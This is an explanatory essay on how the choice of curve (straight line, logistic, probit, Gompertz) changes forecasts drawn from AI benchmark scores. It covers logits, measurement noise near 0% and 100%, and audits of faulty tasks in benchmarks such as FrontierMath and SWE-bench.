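# How the choice of curve changes forecasts from AI benchmark scores

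## What is being extrapolated, and why does the 100% limit matter?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it solves. Forecasters collect these scores over months or years, fit a curve to them and extend it to estimate when AI models will reach some level of skill in, for example, mathematics or breaking into computer systems. Because a score cannot pass 100%, any rising trend must eventually flatten, but the scores available at the time of the forecast may give little sign of where. Forecasters therefore have to assume a type of curve, which statisticians call the functional form, before they fit it to the scores, and two reasonable assumptions can give dates years apart.

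### From tasks to a percentage

The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes the typical benchmark as a varied collection of tasks plus a rule for combining the results, such as the fraction completed. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a fairly clear example. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the left grid of each pair into the right one, then apply it to a new grid. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the benchmark, it allowed two attempts per puzzle and put 120 puzzles in the set used for its public ranking, so each puzzle is worth about 0.8 of a percentage point. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, though the human panel averaged 60%.

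A benchmark score can change while the AI model stays the same. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes a score as a function of the AI model's ability, the benchmark version, the prompts and tools, the computing budget and the scoring procedure, plus random error. In an extreme case, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark made of small interactive games, when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and up to 99.9% when the set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A forecaster who put scores from both set-ups on one trend line would mistake the effect of the set-up for progress in AI models.

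### What goes on the two axes

Forecasters plot an AI model's benchmark score on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis shows either the model's release date or its training compute, which is the amount of computation used to train it.

Most forecasts cover only the best AI models, because developers also release small, cheap ones that would drag the trend down. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) defines this group, the frontier, as the AI models for which no other AI model has both a lower value on the horizontal axis and a higher score. When the axis shows release dates, this means that no earlier AI model scored higher, and when it shows training compute, that no AI model trained with less compute did.

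Compute is appealing because it is closer to a cause of progress than the calendar is, but developers of the leading AI models have largely stopped publishing it. In an audit of 62 selected AI models, Costa found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones (those whose developers keep the trained weights private), and none for any closed release from 2026. Costa also warns against treating the gaps as random, because disclosure varies by developer and year. Release dates are public, so the calendar is the practical choice for recent AI models.

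Forecasters also have to decide which results count. In late 2025, a trend line for the best score on ARC-AGI-2 could defensibly have passed through any of three points. ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial AI model it had verified, and 54% for a system from Poetiq that ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a loop of checking and revising, at about $30 a puzzle. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reported 45.1% for Deep Think, a specialised reasoning mode of Gemini 3.

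### One benchmark from 3% to 96%

When ARC-AGI-2 launched in March 2025, ARC Prize listed AI scores from 0% to about 4%, with the top score estimated from partial results. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that the best entries scored 3.0% on 14 May 2025. They also advised against reading much into scores under 5%, since incidental pattern matches could produce them. A forecaster at that date therefore had effectively no trend to extend.

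Eighteen months later the best score was 95.8%. The table shows some of the leading scores from that period. The February 2026 figure comes from Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, and the later ones come from *Results*, ARC Prize's public list.

| Date | AI model | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | 45.1% |
| 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded (Google) | 84.6% |
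| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.2% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 92.5% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 95.0% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 95.8% |

A straight line through the scores of November 2025 and February 2026 crosses 100% in March 2026. Eight months later, the best AI model still missed the equivalent of five puzzles out of 120. The best score rose by the equivalent of one puzzle between September and November 2026.

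Some of the rise may reflect familiarity with the format. In late 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's mapping of numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in the training data, but could not tell how much that had helped the model.

Scores on other benchmarks have also risen quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best AI models score so close to the top that the scores no longer separate them. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in May 2026. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the more restrictive of its two set-ups.

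### Percentage points, odds and logits

A ten-point gain removes a larger share of an AI model's failures near the top of the scale than in the middle. A model that improves from 50% to 60% goes from failing 50 tasks in 100 to failing 40, while one that improves from 89% to 99% goes from failing 11 to failing 1. The leading score on ARC-AGI-2 rose by 81.6 points in the nine months to February 2026 and by 11.2 points in the nine months after, but progress may have slowed less than the difference in points suggests.

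The difference shows up in the odds of success, which are the ratio of solved tasks to unsolved ones, p/(1−p), where p is the score written as a fraction. Going from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, which multiplies them by 1.5. The same ten-point gain from 89% to 99% raises the odds from about 8.1 to 99, which multiplies them by about 12. Gains near the bottom of the scale behave the same way as gains near the top, so going from 1% to 11% also multiplies the odds by about 12.

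The essay *General capability* offers one way to see why odds are a natural unit. It treats every task as a game between the AI model and the benchmark, in which a correct answer is a win. A model that scores 50% wins as often as it loses. A model that scores 33% wins once for every two losses, so it has half the odds. Chess ratings use much the same arithmetic.

Forecasters usually take one more step and use the logarithm of the odds, called the logit:

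logit(p) = log(p/(1−p))

On this scale, multiplying the odds becomes adding a fixed amount. With natural logarithms, 50% has a logit of 0, 60% of 0.41, 89% of 2.09 and 99% of 4.60. The scale has no upper or lower end, so a trend in logits can rise in a straight line forever without implying a score above 100%. The formula that converts a logit x back into a score is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1+e^−x). It has the shape of a stretched S, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. (A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite logit, which is a nuisance in practice.)

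In logits, the leading ARC-AGI-2 score rose by about 5.2 in the nine months to February 2026 and by about 1.4 in the nine months after. Progress therefore slowed by a factor of under four, compared with a factor of seven when measured in percentage points. The 5.2 is uncertain because the starting score is within the range that Chollet and colleagues treat as noise, but starting from 5% would still give a rise of 4.6, and so a slowdown. The percentage scale therefore explains only part of the apparent change of pace. The rest has some other cause, perhaps a few exceptionally hard or faulty puzzles.

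Costa tested the logit using six AI models with scores on both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On a scale that suits both exams, one might expect the harder one to lower every model's score by about the same amount, which would give a slope of 1 between the two sets of scores. The slope was 0.98 in logits and 1.31 in raw percentages. This favours the logit over the raw score, but six models are very few, and the 95% interval for the logit slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16. The probit, another S-shaped transformation, did about as well, with a slope of 1.04.

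*General capability* raises a deeper objection, that the link function, the formula that turns a bounded score into an unbounded number, itself determines how far apart two AI models appear to be. Other link functions can fit benchmark data equally well, so we can only assume that equal steps in logits are equal steps in ability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* advises against extending trend lines on most benchmark plots at all. Both essays' objections are well founded when someone wants to know how much better AI models have become, but they have less force against a forecast of the score itself. To predict when an AI model will reach 90% on a given benchmark, a forecaster needs only a scale on which the past trend continues, not units of true ability.

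### Two choices inside one curve

An AI model's scores can be treated as reflecting a single underlying number, its ability. This is a simplification, since a model can be strong at code and weak at images. Forecasting a score then requires one assumption about how ability maps to score and another about how ability changes over time. People often fail to separate the two.

The mapping from ability to score has a roughly known shape, which Epoch AI divides into three regions. An AI model far too weak for a benchmark scores no better than a guesser. When a model's ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, its score rises roughly in proportion to gains in ability. A model far too strong for the benchmark scores close to 100% however much stronger it becomes. The same improvement in ability can therefore raise scores a lot on one benchmark and very little on another. In Epoch AI's data,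 GPT-4 in March 2023 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition problems in August 2025, a gain of 90 points over GPT-4, whereas the largest possible gain over GPT-4 on GSM8K was eight points.

How ability changes over time is a separate and much less certain matter. It might climb at a steady pace, speed up or level off. Suppose it climbs steadily, by one logit every six months, on a benchmark where the leading AI model starts at 12%. The scores at six-month intervals are then 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Anyone looking only at the percentages would see a surge followed by a plateau, although the pace of improvement never changed. This is why, as *General capability* points out, slowing scores on a nearly saturated benchmark do not prove that AI progress has slowed. Steadily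 rising scores can mislead too. If a score rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the steps in logits are 0.41, 0.44, 0.54 and 0.81, so under the same mapping ability is accelerating.

Forecasters deal with the 100% limit in three main ways:

- They extend the score itself in a straight line. This treats score as proportional to ability, which is roughly right in the middle of the range and wrong near the ends.
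- They fit an S-curve to the score, so that the forecast flattens out before it reaches 100%.
- They estimate an ability behind the scores on many benchmarks, with methods from item response theory (a branch of educational testing), and extend that ability, which has no upper limit.

An S-curve fitted directly to scores combines both assumptions in one formula. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* uses y = σ(ax+b), where y is the score, x is the quantity on the horizontal axis, and a and b are fitted to the data. The logistic curve σ is the assumption about how ability maps to score. Ability itself is the straight line ax+b, so when x is release date, the formula also assumes that ability rises at a constant rate. If the forecast is wrong, the error alone does not show which assumption failed.

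In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the abilities of 179 AI models from their scores on 38 benchmarks. They used an S-curve to relate ability to score and did not use release dates. When they then plotted the abilities against time, the frontier had risen in a roughly straight line. They therefore found a steady pace in the estimates, whereas fitting an S-curve directly to scores over time assumes one. Their result still depends on the S-curve, because a different curve would have spaced the same AI models differently and could have bent the line.

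## How do straight lines and S-curves get different dates from the same scores?

Suppose the best AI model scores 10% on a benchmark today, and the best one a year from now scores 20%. A straight line through those two scores reaches 90% eight years after the first. A logistic curve through the same scores reaches it in 5.4 years, and other common S-curves take from 4.1 to 8.6 years. All of these curves match both scores exactly. Their dates differ because choosing a curve means assuming how quickly scores will rise above 20%, where no AI model has scored yet.

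### The formulas

In the formulas below, y is the score as a fraction, t is time in years, and a and b are numbers the forecaster fits to the data.

With a straight line, y = a + bt, the predicted score rises by the same number of percentage points every year and can go below 0% or above 100%.

The logistic curve is y = σ(a + bt), or logit(y) = a + bt, so the odds of success grow by the same factor every year. The curve is symmetric around 50%, so it levels off near 100% as gradually as it rises from 0%.

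The logistic curve y = Lσ(a+bt) has a free upper limit L, which is fitted along with a and b. The score rises fastest at L/2 and levels off at L. This curve suits a benchmark whose real ceiling might be below 100%, for example because some answers in its answer key are wrong.

Three other S-curves swap the logit for a different link function:

| Curve | Formula | What changes steadily |
|---|---|---|
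| Probit | y = Φ(a+bt), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution | The score's position under a bell curve, in standard deviations |
| Complementary log-log | y = 1 − exp(−exp(a+bt)) | −log(1−y) grows by a fixed percentage a year |
| Gompertz (also called log-log) | y = exp(−exp(−(a+bt))) | −log(y) shrinks by a fixed percentage a year |

### Where a line is good enough

The choice between a straight line and a logistic curve hardly matters in the middle of the scale. Von Hippel (2015), in *Linear vs. Logistic Probability Models*, gives a rule of thumb from social statistics that the two fit about equally well between 20% and 80%, because the log odds are almost a linear function of the probability in that range. Allison (2017) accepts this rule even while arguing for the logistic model in *In Defense of Logit*.

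A straight line drawn between the points where a logistic curve crosses 20% and 80% stays within 1.7 percentage points of the curve between them. Forecasts within that range are also close. If a score rises from 30% to 40% in a year, a straight line through those two scores reaches 60% in 3.0 years, counting from the 30% score, and a logistic curve reaches it in 2.8.

Forecasters often want dates for scores outside the range. Say a benchmark's leading score took two years to climb from 20% to 80% along a logistic curve. A straight line through those end points reaches 90% four months later, while the logistic curve takes seven months. To reach 99%, the line takes about eight months and the logistic curve about 28.

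### Starting low: from 10% to 20%

In the opening example, the line gains 10 points a year and needs 80 points, so it takes 8.0 years to reach 90%.

On a logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor each year. A score of 10% means odds of 1/9, and 20% means odds of 1/4, so the odds grew by a factor of 2.25 in the year. A score of 90% means odds of 9, which is 81 times the starting odds. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes log(81)/log(2.25), or about 5.4 years. The same method works for the other curves, with each curve's own link function in place of the log odds.

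| Curve through 10% and 20% | Score at year 2 | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 37.7% | 2.5 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Logistic | 36.0% | 2.7 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Probit | 34.4% | 2.9 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Straight line | 30.0% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Gompertz | 32.5% | 3.4 | 8.6 | 15.2 |

On all four S-curves, the first ten points are part of the slow growth near the bottom of the scale, so the forecast pace then picks up. On the logistic curve, the score rises 10 points in the first year but about 20 points a year around the 50% mark. The straight line reaches 50% last because its pace stays constant.

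After that, the order depends on the tails, meaning the shape of each curve close to 0% and 100%. The logistic and probit curves are both symmetrical, so since each takes one year to go from 10% to 20%, each also takes one year to go from 80% to 90%. Between 10% and 90%, they differ only in how long they take to go from 20% to 80%, which is 3.4 years for the logistic and 3.8 for the probit. The probit has thinner tails, so it rises faster near the bottom, relative to its speed in the middle, than the logistic does. Because both curves take a year to go from 10% to 20%, the probit must be slower in the middle. It also rises faster than the logistic near the top, and overtakes it before 99%.

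The complementary log-log and Gompertz curves are lopsided, and each is the other rotated by 180 degrees. The complementary log-log has a long tail at the bottom and a short one at the top. Near 0% it grows almost exponentially, much as the logistic does, but near 100% each tenfold drop in the failure rate takes less time than the last. In the example, the failure rate takes 11 months to fall from 10% to 1%, and under seven months to fall from 1% to 0.1%.

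The Gompertz curve has its long tail at the top. Near 100%, the failure rate in the example falls by about 30% a year, compared with 56% on the logistic curve. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes 6.6 years, compared with 3.0 on the logistic curve. Because of this slowdown near the top, an S-curve can reach 50% sooner than a straight line but 90% later.

Some published forecasts use an exponential curve, which assumes that the score grows by a fixed percentage each year. If a score rises from 10% to 20% in a year, an exponential through those two points doubles every year, reaching 90% 3.2 years after the first score and passing 100% about two months later. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises a chart that fits an exponential to scores on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. On 5 March 2026 the fitted curve stood at 87%, above the latest AI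 model's 83%, and it was due to pass 100% around 21 April. An exponential can look convincing at low scores because the lower tail of a logistic curve is nearly exponential.

### Can the data choose between the curves?

Waiting a year for a third score would give only limited help in choosing a curve. At year 2 the five curves in the table span 30% to 38%, and neighbouring curves are less than three points apart. On a benchmark of 120 tasks, a score in that range has a standard error of about four points from chance alone, if we treat the tasks as independent. A third score could count against one of the extremes, but it could not reliably separate a logistic curve from a probit, or a probit from a Gompertz curve. The logistic and probit dates for 90% are five months apart, and the probit and Gompertz dates are almost three years apart.

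Much richer data can leave the same ambiguity. ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*, had AI models work on 134 long tasks for at least 12 hours each and tracked how the average score rose during the run. The horizontal axis was therefore the logarithm of working time, not release date, but the candidate curves were the same ones, each with a free upper limit. (The study's Weibull curve is a complementary log-log curve in log time.) The typical errors, in points on a 100-point scale, were:

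| Curve | Fit error |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.390 |
| Probit | 0.398 |
| Gompertz | 0.402 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.404 |
| Straight line | 0.717 |

S-curves fit the data clearly better than a line, though the line had one fewer number to adjust. The S-curves' fits differ from each other by at most 0.014 of a point, which is too little to justify choosing a forecast of 4.1 years over one of 8.6. ByteDance Seed prefers the logistic form mainly for a theoretical reason: if each solved part of a task helps to solve the rest, progress should be fastest when about half is done.

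### Starting high: from 80% to 90%

Now suppose a score rises from 80% to 90% in a year. The straight line reaches 100% one year later and then exceeds it, so its forecasts beyond that date are impossible. On the logistic curve, the odds rise from 4 to 9, again a factor of 2.25. A year later they are 20.25, which is a score of 95.3%. A score of 99% means odds of 99, or 11 times the odds at 90%, so going from 90% to 99% takes log(11)/log(2.25), or about three years.

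From this starting point, the S-curves' forecasts are closer together. One year after the 90% score, they range from 95.1% to 96.3%. The forecast time from 90% to 99% ranges from 1.9 years with the complementary log-log, the Gompertz's mirror image, to 3.1 years with the Gompertz.

The line's error has also changed direction. Starting from 10% and 20%, the line reached 90% more than two years later than the logistic curve, but starting from 80% and 90%, it reaches 99% about two years earlier. Whether a straight line is a cautious or aggressive choice therefore depends on where the scores are when the forecaster draws it.

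### Why early scores cannot reveal the upper limit

So far every S-curve has had a limit of L = 100%. If we let L vary, we can learn almost nothing from the two scores in the opening example about where progress will end, because a logistic curve with any limit above 20% can pass exactly through 10% and 20%. With L = 50%, the scores at years 2, 3 and 4 are 32%, 41% and 46%, and the curve never reaches 90%. With L = 100%, they are 36%, 56% and 74%.

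The two versions are only four points apart at year 2. The version that stops at 50% is even closer to the Gompertz curve, which is at 32.5% that year and continues to 100%. Smaller changes to the limit also shift the forecast date. Setting L = 95% moves the date for reaching 90% from 5.4 to 6.1 years.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the problem with the equation for the logistic curve's speed:

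y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y′ is how fast the score is rising and k is the initial growth rate (the b of the earlier formulas). While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1, so the limit barely affects growth. Early data can therefore determine k but not L. In our example, a curve with a limit of 50% and k = 0.98 looks nearly the same in the early data as one with a limit of 100% and k = 0.81.

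That argument assumes the true curve is logistic. The problem gets worse if the curve belongs to a wider family. Sandberg and colleagues describe S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their limit, L, and only then slow down. For these curves, even infinitely many perfectly accurate early measurements would contain no information about L.

*Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) shows how far along the curve the data have to go. The post simulates a logistic curve with a true limit of 1, adds a little noise and asks standard software to recover the limit:

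- With data from the lower tail only, the software found no answer.
- With data up to the midpoint, it still found none.
- With data up to 88% of the limit, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70.
- With data up to 95% of the limit, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

Adding more points in the same part of the curve did not fix the failed fits. A forecaster whose best score so far is 20% cannot make up for the lack of higher scores by testing more AI models that score below 20%.

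A forecaster can always get an estimate from early data, but the estimate may come from the method rather than the data. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates of L, the curve's upper limit, tend to settle near twice the current level, because the fitted curve's midpoint falls close to the present. For a benchmark at 20%, that would suggest a limit of 40%. They recommend treating such an estimate as a lower bound unless there is reason to expect an early and sharp slowdown. One of their examples is a July 2020 forecast that COVID-19 infections worldwide would total 14.12 million. When they wrote in 2021, the count was already at least ten times as high.

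Switching to another formula does not solve the problem. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares S-curves with power laws, in which the gap to the limit shrinks by a fixed percentage each time compute doubles. It finds that S-curves are more stable for bounded scores and that power laws recover the right limit only when fitted to the high-compute end of the data.

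It helps to know an S-curve's upper limit from evidence other than the scores. For most benchmarks the obvious candidate is 100%, which *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* uses for every benchmark but one. The exception is RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 is the level of a human expert, so AI models can exceed it. For RE-Bench, the paper uses 1.67, the average of the benchmark creators' estimates of the best achievable results. Outside evidence for a limit is much harder to find when a quantity has no natural maximum, such as the length of task an AI model can complete. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) also fits an S-curve to this quantity.

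Even a well-estimated upper limit may depend on the test conditions as much as on the tasks. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) follows OpenAI's GPT-4 report in assuming that the negative logarithm of the success rate is a power law in training compute plus a constant, E₀. The success rate then follows a Gompertz curve, a type of S-curve, in the logarithm of compute, with an upper limit of L = e^(−E₀). In one version of the fit, E₀ fell from 3.87 to 0 as the number of attempts allowed per problem rose to about 300, which raised the limit from about 2% to 100% on the same problems.

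### Early forecasts of language-model scores

Forecasters faced these choices as soon as they had a series of language models to extrapolate from. In December 2020, Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used the published scores of eight AI models of different sizes, up to the full GPT-3, to project how larger models would score. It plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss. Loss measures a model's error in predicting the next word of a text, and it falls predictably as training compute grows. Finnveden rescaled the scores so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant an estimated maximum.

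The case for an S-curve was that AI models guess at first, then improve exponentially as they pick up useful rules of thumb, and finally converge slowly on the best score the task allows. Because the midpoint of such a curve is hard to locate without many data points beyond it, Finnveden fitted both straight lines and logistic curves, fixing the logistic curves to run from 0 to 1.

Finnveden expected the straight lines and the logistic curves to err in opposite directions. The lines would probably give dates that were too early for scores above 90%, since progress should slow before then. The logistic curves seemed a better central guess, but their predicted scores were more likely to be too low than too high, because the trends still looked straight and might stay that way up to 80% or 90%. A few tasks fitted no line. On arithmetic and on unscrambling words, scores stayed flat across the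 smaller AI models and then rose sharply.

Google's April 2022 results for PaLM, a much larger AI model than GPT-3, allowed a first check of the forecasts. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden compared them with the logistic curves fitted to the GPT-3 family alone. PaLM's average was on the trend, but results for separate groups of tasks varied more. SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, was above the trend, and question answering was below it. Finnveden treated the average as weak evidence because the weighting of the benchmarks was arbitrary. Training methods had also improved in the two years since GPT-3, so a result on the trend might have been slightly disappointing. Finnveden added that the choice of S-curves was never very well justified.

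David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) related training compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Owen could predict the aggregate score but not the scores on individual tasks.

The EdgeBench results suggest that a smooth S-curve is a reasonable assumption for a broad benchmark but a poor one for a particular skill, such as finding one type of software flaw. Scores on single tasks plateau for long periods, jump suddenly and occasionally fall, but the jumps come at different times and largely even out in the average. The error of the fitted S-curve fell steadily as ByteDance Seed averaged over more tasks, from one to all 134.

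Later work has mostly confirmed that performance on single tasks is hard to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls. They found a close fit to a line in only 39% of cases, even after transforming the scores to straighten the trend, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists some other trends that researchers have found, including scores that fall as AI models get larger and scores that fall before they rise. None of the curves in this section can describe these trends, because once fitted to rising scores they can only go up.

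Forecasts are better when researchers control the training and leave out scores near chance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) used only runs that scored at least five points above random guessing, and predicted the accuracy of AI models with up to 6.7 times the training compute to within three points on average. Both functional forms it tested were this accurate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses the shortage of informative early scores by giving AI models hints of varying strength, and uses the results from smaller models to predict how the largest will score without hints. Its curves have lower and upper limits that need not be 0% and 100%, and one version stays flat at a floor until the AI models are large enough for scores to start rising.

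## What goes wrong when scores are close to 0% or 100%?

The examples so far have treated scores as exact, but real scores come from a limited number of tasks, some of them faulty. Both problems matter most near 0% and 100%, where a small change in the score means a large change in the logit. Researchers also tend to replace a benchmark with a harder one as AI models approach 100%, which distorts any average across benchmarks.

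### Noise near the ends of the scale

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks its creators could have written, so an AI model's score is partly luck. If the n tasks are independent and the model's true success rate is p, the typical size of this luck, called the standard error, is √(p(1−p)/n). A small change in the score changes the logit by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the logit:

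SE ≈ 1/√(n·p·(1−p))

On a benchmark of 40 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points, or 0.32 logits. A score of 5% or 95% has a smaller standard error in percentage points (3.4) but a larger one in logits (0.73). Reducing the error to 0.32 logits would take about 210 tasks at a score of 95%, and about 1,000 at 99%.

Noise this large can hide a trend. Suppose ability rises by one logit every six months, and two AI models released six months apart both score around 95% on 40 tasks. The standard error of the difference between them is about one logit, as large as six months of progress, though it is somewhat smaller if the two models tend to fail the same tasks. The latest rise in the best ARC-AGI-2 score, from 95.0% to 95.8%, is a gain of 0.18 logits, while the standard error of the later score alone is about 0.46 logits.

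### Scores of exactly 0% and 100%

Because a score of 0% or 100% has no finite logit, forecasters usually add half a task to both the successes and the failures. If an AI model solves k of n tasks, the corrected logit is:

log((k+½)/(n−k+½))

Adding half a task to both the passes and the failures gives a perfect score a logit of 4.4 on 40 tasks and 6.9 on 500. The gap of 2.5 comes entirely from the number of tasks, but on a trend of one logit every six months it would look like 15 months of progress. Adding half a task is also only a convention, and adding a whole task instead gives a logit of 3.7 on 40 tasks.

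At the other end, an AI model that fails all 40 tasks may still be able to solve some tasks of that kind. With a true success rate of 7.2%, it would fail all 40 one time in 20. Failing 500 out of 500 is much stronger evidence of a low success rate, because the true rate would have to be as low as 0.6% for that to happen one time in 20.

Ordinary error bars understate this uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that the bars shrink to nothing at 0% and 100%, because their width depends on p(1−p), where p is the observed success rate. In their simulations with 100 questions, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. After a perfect score on 40 tasks,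 the 95% Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%.

### Correcting for guesses and faulty tasks

On many benchmarks, realistic scores range from above 0% to below 100%. Random guessing on four-choice questions gives about 25%. If 5% of the tasks are too faulty to solve, a flawless AI model scores 95%.

Epoch AI corrects for both when it combines benchmarks. Like Finnveden, it rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and, where it knows the error rate, the highest possible score counts as 1. With an observed score y, a floor g and a ceiling c, the formula is:

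rescaled score = (y−g)/(c−g)

The logit of the rescaled score is log((y−g)/(c−y)). If 5% of tasks are unsolvable (c = 0.95) and there is no guessing (g = 0), an observed score of 90% becomes 90/95, or 94.7%, and its logit rises from 2.20 to 2.89. Rescaling adds only 0.11 logits at an observed 50%, but 1.79 at 94%, one percentage point below the ceiling.

Correcting for a benchmark's floor and ceiling can change the apparent pace of progress. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, a gain of 0.37 logits. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93.5%, the gain is 0.83 logits, more than twice as large.

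### What audits have found

Estimates of a benchmark's error rate can change a lot. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. When Epoch AI first rechecked a random sample, it found errors in about 5% of the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI uses an error rate of 43% for the three easier tiers of the original version, which implies a ceiling of 57%.

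Under that ceiling, an observed score of 40% becomes 70%. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to the uncorrected scores would have placed an AI model that scored 40% before the curve's midpoint, although it was already well past that point. All the models' scores rose in the new version, but their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

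There was an earlier sign of the low ceiling. When GPT-5 was current, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled all of Epoch's runs across models and found that together they had solved 57% of the problems. The exact match with the later ceiling may be a coincidence, since some sound problems were probably too hard for those models. Still, when a large share of tasks remains unsolved after many attempts by many models, that is a good reason to check the tasks for flaws.

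In SWE-bench Verified, AI models try to fix 500 real issues in open-source Python software, and hidden tests check the fixes. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. The table shows the scores from those six months adjusted for each error rate, assuming faulty tasks are unsolvable.

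| Share of unsolvable tasks | 74.9% becomes | 80.9% becomes | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.9% | 80.9% | 0.35 |
| 5% | 78.8% | 85.2% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 83.2% | 89.9% | 0.58 |
| 16.4% | 89.6% | 96.8% | 1.25 |

The last row probably overstates the gain, because AI models can sometimes solve faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release history. OpenAI concluded that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. Anthropic disputes that this explains the gains of its Claude Mythos Preview, according to *SWE-bench*, a set of notes on that model's documentation.

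OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Subtracting those tasks would give a ceiling of 70%, but the best score on the 731 public tasks had already risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Scores could exceed 70% partly because some faults raise them. Human reviewers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 tasks, found that weak tests were the most common fault. Subtracting only the tasks in which OpenAI's reviewers found other faults would still give a ceiling of about 75%, below the best score, so AI models must have passed some of those tasks too. To set a ceiling, a forecaster needs the share of tasks that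 AI models cannot pass, which may be much smaller than the share that are faulty.

Published error rates also need checking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a rate of 42% for GSM8K, which would imply a ceiling of 58% on a benchmark where leading AI models score about 95%. The number appears to come from a misreading of *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which used patterns in AI models' answers to pick out the 50 most suspicious questions. Experts confirmed that 42 of those 50 were invalid. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) puts the error rate for GSM8K as a whole at about 5%.

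A ceiling can also differ between AI models. Truong and colleagues found that one automatic grader for GSM8K accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so an AI model could lose points because of how it formatted its answers. After the benchmark was revised, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second-highest.

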